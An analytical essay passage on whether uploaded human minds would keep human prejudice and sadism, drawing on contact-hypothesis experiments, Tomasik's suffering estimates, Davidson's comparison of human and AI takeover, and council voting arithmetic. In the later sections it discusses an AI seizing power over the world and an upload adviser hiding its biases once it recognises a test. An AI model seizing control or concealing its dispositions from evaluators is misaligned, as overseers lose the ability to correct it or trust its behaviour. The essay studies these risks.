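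Bostrom suggests using only volunteers in a closely supervised society of emulations, and letting them withdraw whenever they like. The builders would store those who left and promise to restart them later in much better conditions. He thinks a well-funded project without competitors could do this. A company racing against competitors might not be able to, unless its rivals had to do the same.

Somebody also has to decide which loyalties are defects. The people deciding would have in-group biases of their own, and might see a rival's patriotism as fanaticism while approving of their own. Bostrom's panel of unaltered copies wouldn't solve this, because copies of one person would share that person's prejudices.

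### Football after a war

Builders might avoid these difficulties by leaving uploads as they are and changing their experiences. The best-known idea is the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis. In 1954 he proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when their members have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of the authorities.

Salma Mousa tested it under hard conditions. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians from the area. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes two-month football leagues for 42 amateur Christian teams. Each team had to accept at least three extra players. A randomly chosen half of the teams got Muslims, whom ISIS had also driven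 from their homes, and the other half got more Christians.

These are the differences between Christians with Muslim teammates and Christians without them:

| Behaviour | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 percentage points more likely |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | 26 points more likely |
| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | 13 points more likely |
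| Came to a dinner with Muslim players and their families | No detectable difference |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable difference |
| Gave their survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable difference |

The effect on training extended beyond existing teammates, since 15% of the mixed teams recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood. But the players' new tolerance was mostly limited to football. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering as much as before, although they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

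Effort may explain part of the contrast, since voting for a good sportsman takes a moment and the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away. Mousa also found signs that players on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests contact may need to go very well before it changes how people treat outsiders they haven't met.

If uploads become powerful, how they treat strangers will matter most, because an upload that governed a country would make nearly all its decisions about people it would never meet.

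### Smaller effects in larger studies

The leagues were more ambitious than most experiments on reducing prejudice. In *Prejudice Reduction* (2020), Paluck, Porat and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments and found that about three-quarters tested something brief and cheap, such as imagining a pleasant conversation with an outsider. Only 8% of these brief treatments had a follow-up a day or more later.

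The average effect across all 418 experiments was $d = 0.36$, but it was 0.61 in experiments that treated 25 people or fewer and 0.19 in those that treated at least 78. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), an effect of 0.61 would move someone who rates black people at 40 to 53, while an effect of 0.19 would move them to 44. The most likely reason for the difference is publication bias, which distorts small experiments most because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance.

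Estimates for contact have shrunk similarly. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found only 27 studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect was 0.39 overall and 0.25 for prejudice about ethnicity, religion or immigration. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) combined 41 experiments whose researchers had named their main outcomes in advance, covering nearly 40,000 people according to *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* (Phillips, 2026). The average effect was about 0.1, which means a randomly chosen person who had the contact would be less prejudiced than one who hadn't about 53% of the time. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Lowe also found that contact changes how people treat the outsiders they have met more than how they treat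 the rest of that group.

A more favourable review, *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, reports an average effect of 0.37 across various kinds of field experiment. For contact between groups, Lowe's estimate deserves more weight, because researchers who commit to an outcome in advance can't later pick the one that looks best.

The kind of contact also matters. In an Indian cricket league that Paluck and colleagues describe, playing alongside men of other castes generally reduced prejudice, while playing against them had mixed effects at best. In northern Nigeria, Christian and Muslim men took a 16-week computer course together or in separate classes. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less in games with money, though they were just as prejudiced in their attitudes. According to the 2019 review, this was because men in the separate classes discriminated more than men who hadn't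 taken the course. Spending time only with one's own group may therefore increase discrimination, which would be a bad sign for an upload that lived mainly among its copies.

Contact can also backfire. In Lebanon, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) compared contact between Lebanese and refugees with lessons in empathy. The lessons modestly reduced prejudice, but contact seems to have made some Lebanese participants feel their status was threatened. People who received both had the worst results, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, perhaps because they felt threatened when asked to empathise with refugees in the room.

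### Has the circle of concern widened?

Whole societies sometimes change much more than people do in experiments. Between 1984 and 2016, Americans' average rating of gay people on the same 100-point scale rose from 31 to 61. That is an effect size of 1.09, nearly six times the average in the largest experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer attributes changes like this to reasoning. People who have to justify their conduct need reasons that others can accept, and "because he belongs to my tribe" doesn't persuade anyone outside the tribe. Reasoning therefore tends to extend moral concern from relatives to the tribe, then to humanity and eventually to animals. If he is right, uploads with centuries to think might become much less biased than the people they came from.

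But the historical evidence is mixed. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in a factory farm. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that moral concern has also shrunk in some respects. People in many societies once felt strong duties to their dead ancestors and their gods, and modern people feel few, often because they don't believe such beings exist. Biological people who doubted that uploads could feel anything might similarly exclude them from moral concern.

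Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives a less hopeful account of the progress, arguing that attitudes change more because people adapt to new situations than because they become morally better. On this view, tolerance could fade if circumstances changed again. Uploads that had to compete for processors might reason as well as anyone and still justify keeping the processors for themselves.

Both accounts fit the change in Americans' attitudes to gay people between 1984 and 2016, because Americans heard new arguments in those years and also lived in new circumstances.

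### Would more time help?

Some of that change may have happened because people died. If younger people replace 2% of adults each year, nearly half of the original adults will be gone after 32 years, so a society's average opinion can shift a long way even if few individuals change their minds. Uploads wouldn't age, so this source of change would largely disappear. Their society could even use the methods that *AGI and Lock-in* describes to preserve its first members' opinions.

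There is little evidence on how much adults' biases change with further experience. None of the 27 contact studies in the 2019 review tested whether contact between races affects prejudice in people over 25. No one has lived for centuries, as an uploaded mind might, so there is no evidence on how biases change over that span. More time to reflect could help some people notice that a prejudice makes no sense, but others could spend it dwelling on a grievance.

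Long life could help an upload that kept meeting outsiders. Suppose it believes they cooperate 40% of the time, when they actually cooperate 80% of the time. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new experience, good or bad, then on average three meetings will bring the estimate above 50%, the point at which cooperating makes sense in the stag hunt game. But an upload that expects outsiders to let it down has a good reason to avoid them. If it does, it will have no new experiences to correct its estimate, which will still be 40% after a thousand years.

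## How much do these traits weaken the case for uploaded humans?

People who want uploads in charge of the future expect them to start out with human values. The evidence on bias and cruelty supports an objection with five premises:

1. Humans favour their own group, can turn hostile to outsiders and can see victims as less than human, and some humans enjoy cruelty.
2. A faithful emulation would keep these dispositions.
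3. Copying, long life and concentrated power would let the same dispositions do far more harm.
4. Screening, editing and experience would remove them only in part.
5. Some alternative that people could realistically choose would do better.

If all five are true, people should not entrust the future to uploads.

The evidence for the first four premises is fairly good but uneven. In-group bias is the best established trait and also the mildest. Nobody knows how common severe sadism is. The main reason to doubt remedies is that no existing treatment works.

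Together, these four premises show only that a future run by uploads could go badly. A patient who learns that an operation kills one person in twenty has a reason to worry, but she can't decide whether to have it until she knows what happens to people who refuse it. In the same way, the objection succeeds only if

$$E(V \mid \text{uploads}) < E(V \mid \text{alternative}),$$

where $V$ is how good the future turns out to be and $E$ is the average over all the ways it might go. Research on football fans, Slovak teenagers and students with coffee grinders bears on the left-hand side. Suppose it lowers someone's estimate for uploads from 60 to 40 on some scale. That person should change their mind if they put the alternative at 50, but not if they put it at 30.

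The claim that something else would do better than uploaded humans is also the premise people know least about. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the other premises but only 50% sure of this one can't be more than 50% sure that the argument is sound.

How much these traits weaken the case for uploads depends largely on the alternative. If biological people would otherwise stay in charge, the traits hardly count against uploads, because biological people have them too. The objection then rests on what is new about uploads, such as copying and freedom from ageing. If the alternative is designed AI, the traits count for much more, but evidence about humans isn't enough to make the comparison, because a designed AI's dispositions come from training rather than ancestry, and training guarantees neither kindness nor cruelty.

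### Made-up numbers for two futures

Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, put numbers on both sides of a similar comparison. In one future, a rogue AI that nobody controls takes over. In the other, the AI is human-inspired, which means that it pursues human values. Tomasik calls his estimates "made-up" and gives them in arbitrary units. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented:

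| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of programs that suffer as they work | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would regard as crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | | −3.2 |
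| Ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The human-inspired future comes out worse by 18.2 units. Sadists account for most of that gap, since the total would be −213.2 without them, but they cause only about 5% of the suffering in the human-inspired future. Far more comes from people who pursue other goals and don't care enough about the side effects. Tomasik's examples include violent video games with conscious monsters, and spiders eating insects on the ceiling of a simulated party.

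Tomasik also expects empathy to make humans demand gentler experiments than a rogue AI would. This improves the total for the human-inspired future by 20 units, more than sadists worsen it. If people became so careful that experiments subtracted only 20 units instead of 60, the total would rise to −188.2, which is better than the rogue AI's even with sadists included. On these estimates, builders would do more good by widening people's sympathy than by screening out every sadist.

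The ranking of the two futures is fragile. If Tomasik scored the rogue AI's expansion of the universe at −120 instead of −100, its total would fall to −230 and the order would reverse. If the AI had a goal such as eliminating cancer, it might prefer a smaller universe, and he would then change the −100 to something like +50, for a total of −60. He says the analysis has "huge error bars". It is useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the amount of sadism isn't one of the most important.

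A human-inspired AI also isn't an upload. The figure of −15 might still be a fair average for uploads of people chosen at random, but with only a few founders the real figure could be far from it.

Tomasik also worries about minds whose values are almost right, a concern that applies especially well to uploads. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to create people, but one that wanted to create happy human lives and skimped on detail to save computing power might create huge numbers of people with mental disorders. An upload with a slight fault would still care about people, so it might make the same kind of mistake.

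The table leaves out happiness, which also affects whether uploads are worth creating. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) cite an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a trillion of those lived in torment, there would be ten trillion victims, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept this for the sake of so many happy lives, but someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about uploads and still disagree about whether to create them.

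Carl Shulman has given a reason for optimism that depends on adding up happiness and suffering. Suppose people devoted 2% of their resources to producing the most intense happiness possible, and 0.1% to producing the most intense suffering. If equal resources produce equal amounts of each, there would be 20 times as much happiness as suffering, so even a slight tendency towards kindness could make the total positive. But Sotala and Gloor point out that someone might also create suffering to extort concessions from people who want to prevent it.

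### Human morality as a danger

Even people who don't enjoy others' pain could do terrible things if their moral judgement fails in unfamiliar situations. In LessWrong posts from 2018 onwards, listed under *Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that humans have safety problems much like those of AI. A program that learned to recognise cars in daylight may fail at night. Dai suspects that human values also give sensible answers only in a small range of situations, and that sudden power or new technology could push people far outside that range.

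He gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Most people have no reliable instincts about whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, or whether it would make a difference if the player saved it first but never meant to resume it, or if an identical copy were running somewhere else. A government of uploads would face such questions constantly, because its citizens could also be saved, paused and copied.

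One reader replied that instincts protect people from the dangers of reasoning. A theorist may conclude that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and his gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops him. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That seems right, but it offers little protection if the theorist already hates those people.

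Dai also doubts that most people will use extra time to improve their values. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says the vast majority play status games instead of trying to work out what is right by careful reasoning. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that some people's values might be incompatible with an excellent future even if they thought everything through.

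Philosophers have a more general argument for distrusting human values, called evolutionary debunking. If people feel that their own group matters more because this feeling helped their ancestors leave children, the feeling is poor evidence that the group does matter more. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue on such grounds that natural selection may have left some human values defective. But it is hard to decide which evolved values the argument should discredit. Natural selection also favoured parents who loved their children, so an argument that discredited every evolved value would discredit that love as well.

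History gives more specific reasons for concern. Sotala and Gloor mention that Romans watched gladiators, some of them convicted criminals, fight against their will, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer severely. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would cause improper sexual dreams. They may not have enjoyed women's pain, but they thought preventing it mattered less than propriety. A faithful emulation of one of them would have thought so too, and could have kept enforcing that view long after everyone else had dropped it.

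Sotala and Gloor also imagine an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy to run without any rules. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty, because some of those people would be sadists.

Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor summarise, thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". In his view, they keep animals in factory farms because this is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for forced labour.

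West's account of factory farming is plausible, but it is less reassuring about uploads than about animals, because obedient copies like those in Bradley and Saad's story might be the cheapest workers available. He acknowledges that the wish for efficiency could still lead to great suffering, for instance in games full of characters who can feel.

### Empathy and self-criticism

Human brains also produce the wish to stop cruelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe both cruelty and kindness as "oddly human things". Some children learn to be cruel and others to be kind because human brains are predisposed towards both, and a mind with a different origin need not acquire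 either.

*Human Values Are Contingent* suggests how empathy may have evolved. Our ancestors needed to predict whether the people around them would help or betray them. Brains are complicated, but each ancestor had a brain much like everybody else's and could use it as a model. To guess what a rival would do, they could imagine being the rival and notice what they felt inclined to do. This imagining was never fully separate from their own feelings, so someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe may wince as if their own toe hurt.

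Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess and expect the real history to be more complicated. If the guess is roughly right, a designed mind couldn't take the same shortcut, because it wouldn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model. It could learn to predict that a sore toe makes people shout without feeling anything like a wince, while a faithful emulation would still wince.

But a wince doesn't always lead to kindness. People can suppress it. Chester's sadists took pleasure in harming others only when they thought their victims were suffering, so a good sense of what others feel might even help them be cruel. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* proposes that the brain has a "compassion / spite circuit", centred on a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus. Nobody has confirmed that this circuit exists, but if it does, builders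 might find it hard to copy the compassion without the spite.

Uploads might also become less able to empathize with humans by drawing on similar experiences of their own. An upload that had lived for centuries without a body could find a sore toe harder to imagine. It might also misunderstand minds built differently if it assumed they worked like its own.

People can also come to condemn cruelty that their own society practises, as opponents of slavery did. Yudkowsky and Soares largely credit abolition to the Christian belief that God created all humans equal. They would like to think that people would have rejected slavery without this belief, but they read the history as showing that moral progress was more fragile than that. West's account of laziness suggests that machines also helped end slavery by making forced labour less profitable.

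Both explanations may be partly right, and in both, a human brain is not enough by itself to bring about abolition. People with the same kind of brain had kept slaves for thousands of years. An upload made today would have the advantage of coming from someone who grew up after the argument against slavery was won, so its memories would include the conclusion that slavery is wrong. It is less certain that this conclusion would last. Yudkowsky and Soares note that hardly anyone has tested whether a society can keep believing in universal human worth for a century or two after it loses the religion that taught it.

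Another kind of mind wouldn't be safe just because it lacked cruelty. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain, if pain were the simplest way to control what they do. If it had no empathy, it might create far more suffering than an advanced human civilization would, without enjoying it. So the human capacity for sadism isn't by itself a reason to prefer a mind that lacks it. The choice also depends on how much that mind cares about what it does to others.

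### Ruling alone

How much these traits weaken the case for uploaded humans depends on what people would trust uploads to do. An upload might rule alone, share power under institutions that could overrule it, or give advice that others could ignore.

These traits are a very strong objection to letting one upload rule alone, and the objection holds without any evidence about designed AI. Sharing power among several different people, if possible, would probably be better than giving it to one person whose faults nobody else could correct.

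The choice is harder if the only other option is an AI that rules alone. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a similar problem, comparing an AI that seizes the world with a human who uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, because humans are more likely to act out of sadism or revenge, and because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose much of what they reward. But he adds that future training may mostly reward getting tasks done, which could make AI less kind.

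Davidson's most useful point concerns uncertainty. People know roughly how much human values vary, but they know much less about the values of future AI. If the quality of a ruler's values follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average among those who fall below some cut-off $t$ is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

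where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of it below $z$. Suppose that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that only those below −2 would seize power. The humans who seized it would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though the typical AI was better than the typical human.

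These numbers are only an illustration, and Davidson thinks a calculation like this can mislead. Whether someone seizes power may depend more on their respect for rules than on their long-term goals, so an AI that broke the rules might still have good long-term goals.

The calculation also assumes that the ruler took power. If people chose an upload instead, they could try to exclude the worst candidates. Human values would then have the advantage of being familiar, because voters would have some idea of what they were choosing. This advantage would be smaller if only people who badly wanted to rule the world volunteered.

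In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else. Hitler, this reader said, looked after his inner circle because he needed their help, but a ruler who could replace people with more agreeable AIs wouldn't need anyone. The first reader answered that, beyond physical comfort, most of what people want is something from other people, whether love or fear.

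That may be a reason to expect a human ruler to keep people alive, but it doesn't protect them from cruelty, since a tyrant who wants people to cower needs them alive. Davidson offers a different reassurance, that many bad people harm others only to get ahead and would have less reason to do so once they had everything. This might apply to a Machiavellian upload, but it wouldn't apply to a sadistic one, who might only then feel free to hurt people.

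### Sharing power

Institutions protect people well against rare traits and badly against common ones. Suppose that nine uploads, each from a different founder, decide by majority vote. If each has a probability $p$ of supporting some cruel policy, and they decide independently, then it passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}.$$

In the survey on fanaticism, at least 11% of people in each country thought that hell should exist and that some people deserved it. If a randomly chosen ruler had an 11% chance of trying to build hell, the council of nine would have only about a 0.14% chance, or one in 720, of doing so.

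But suppose the policy would give uploads first claim on electricity at biological people's expense, and each upload has an 80% chance of supporting it out of loyalty to its own kind. The council then approves it 98% of the time. This is worse than a single ruler chosen at random, because voting makes a bias that most members share more likely to prevail.

The remedy is to give outsiders power too. If biological people who opposed the policy held four of the nine seats, it would pass only if all five uploads supported it, which has about a 33% chance of happening. If it needed six votes, it couldn't pass unless at least one of the people it would harm voted for it. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to the values that guide AI, in which rival moral views would have something like seats. A similar arrangement could help here, provided the seats didn't all go to people with the same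 loyalties.

The council's seats would also have to go to different minds, since nine fresh copies of one founder would be little safer than a single ruler. Altruism and hostility to outsiders don't always go together, so one could look for altruistic members who aren't hostile to outsiders. But not every member needs to be impartial, as long as outsiders can block a harmful decision.

All of this depends on keeping control of the computers. A hacker who could rewrite five of the nine members would have a majority without persuading anyone. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour making brain emulation technology open to everyone. They think openness would make it safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

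These traits are a good reason to limit what uploads may decide on their own, and to give the people they are most likely to neglect the power to stop them. They are a much weaker reason to exclude uploads from government. Biological politicians have the same biases, and democracies don't require voters to be free of them.

### Advising

Flaws in an upload's values matter less when it has less power. An upload that only gives advice can do less damage, because somebody else has to act on the advice. People could ask it for help with a cure for cancer even if it despised foreigners, just as they accept medicine from researchers whose opinions they have never asked about. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that developers needn't give an AI long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme.

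Bias would still be a problem when the advice concerned people. Uploads would make this easy to test, since two fresh copies of one adviser could be given the same case with a single detail changed. For example, one copy could be told that a Dortmund fan has applied for parole and the other that a Schalke fan has. If the recommendations regularly differ across many such pairs, the adviser is biased. No one can run this test properly on a human judge, who would remember the first case when the second arrived. The test would find only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and an adviser that recognised the test could hide them.

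People would need to be more careful with uploads' advice on how to build AI. Salamon and Shulman hoped that uploaded researchers would help people build safe AI. A prejudice that did little harm in an upload could do much more if the upload built it into a powerful successor. The researchers might not notice the prejudice, particularly if they were all copies of the same person.

Dai has suggested a more ambitious role for uploads, in which an AI's final goal would be whatever human emulations would conclude after careful thought. The emulations would live in a safe, familiar virtual environment, with company but no one trying to manipulate them. This would remove many of the threats and bad examples that bring out hostility. Running the emulations for long enough might be impractical, so the AI would begin by learning from living people instead.

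A critic replied that he would often trust people who were really in a situation over people who reasoned about it from a safe distance. The emulations also have far more influence than an ordinary adviser. If the AI must pursue whatever they conclude and no one can overrule it, they effectively rule, and a prejudice that survived their discussions would shape everything the AI did.

Something similar could happen without any formal arrangement. An upload that thought a thousand times faster than its biological employers could do a year's work for them every nine hours. The employers would soon have to take most of it on trust, and might need another upload's help to check its advice.
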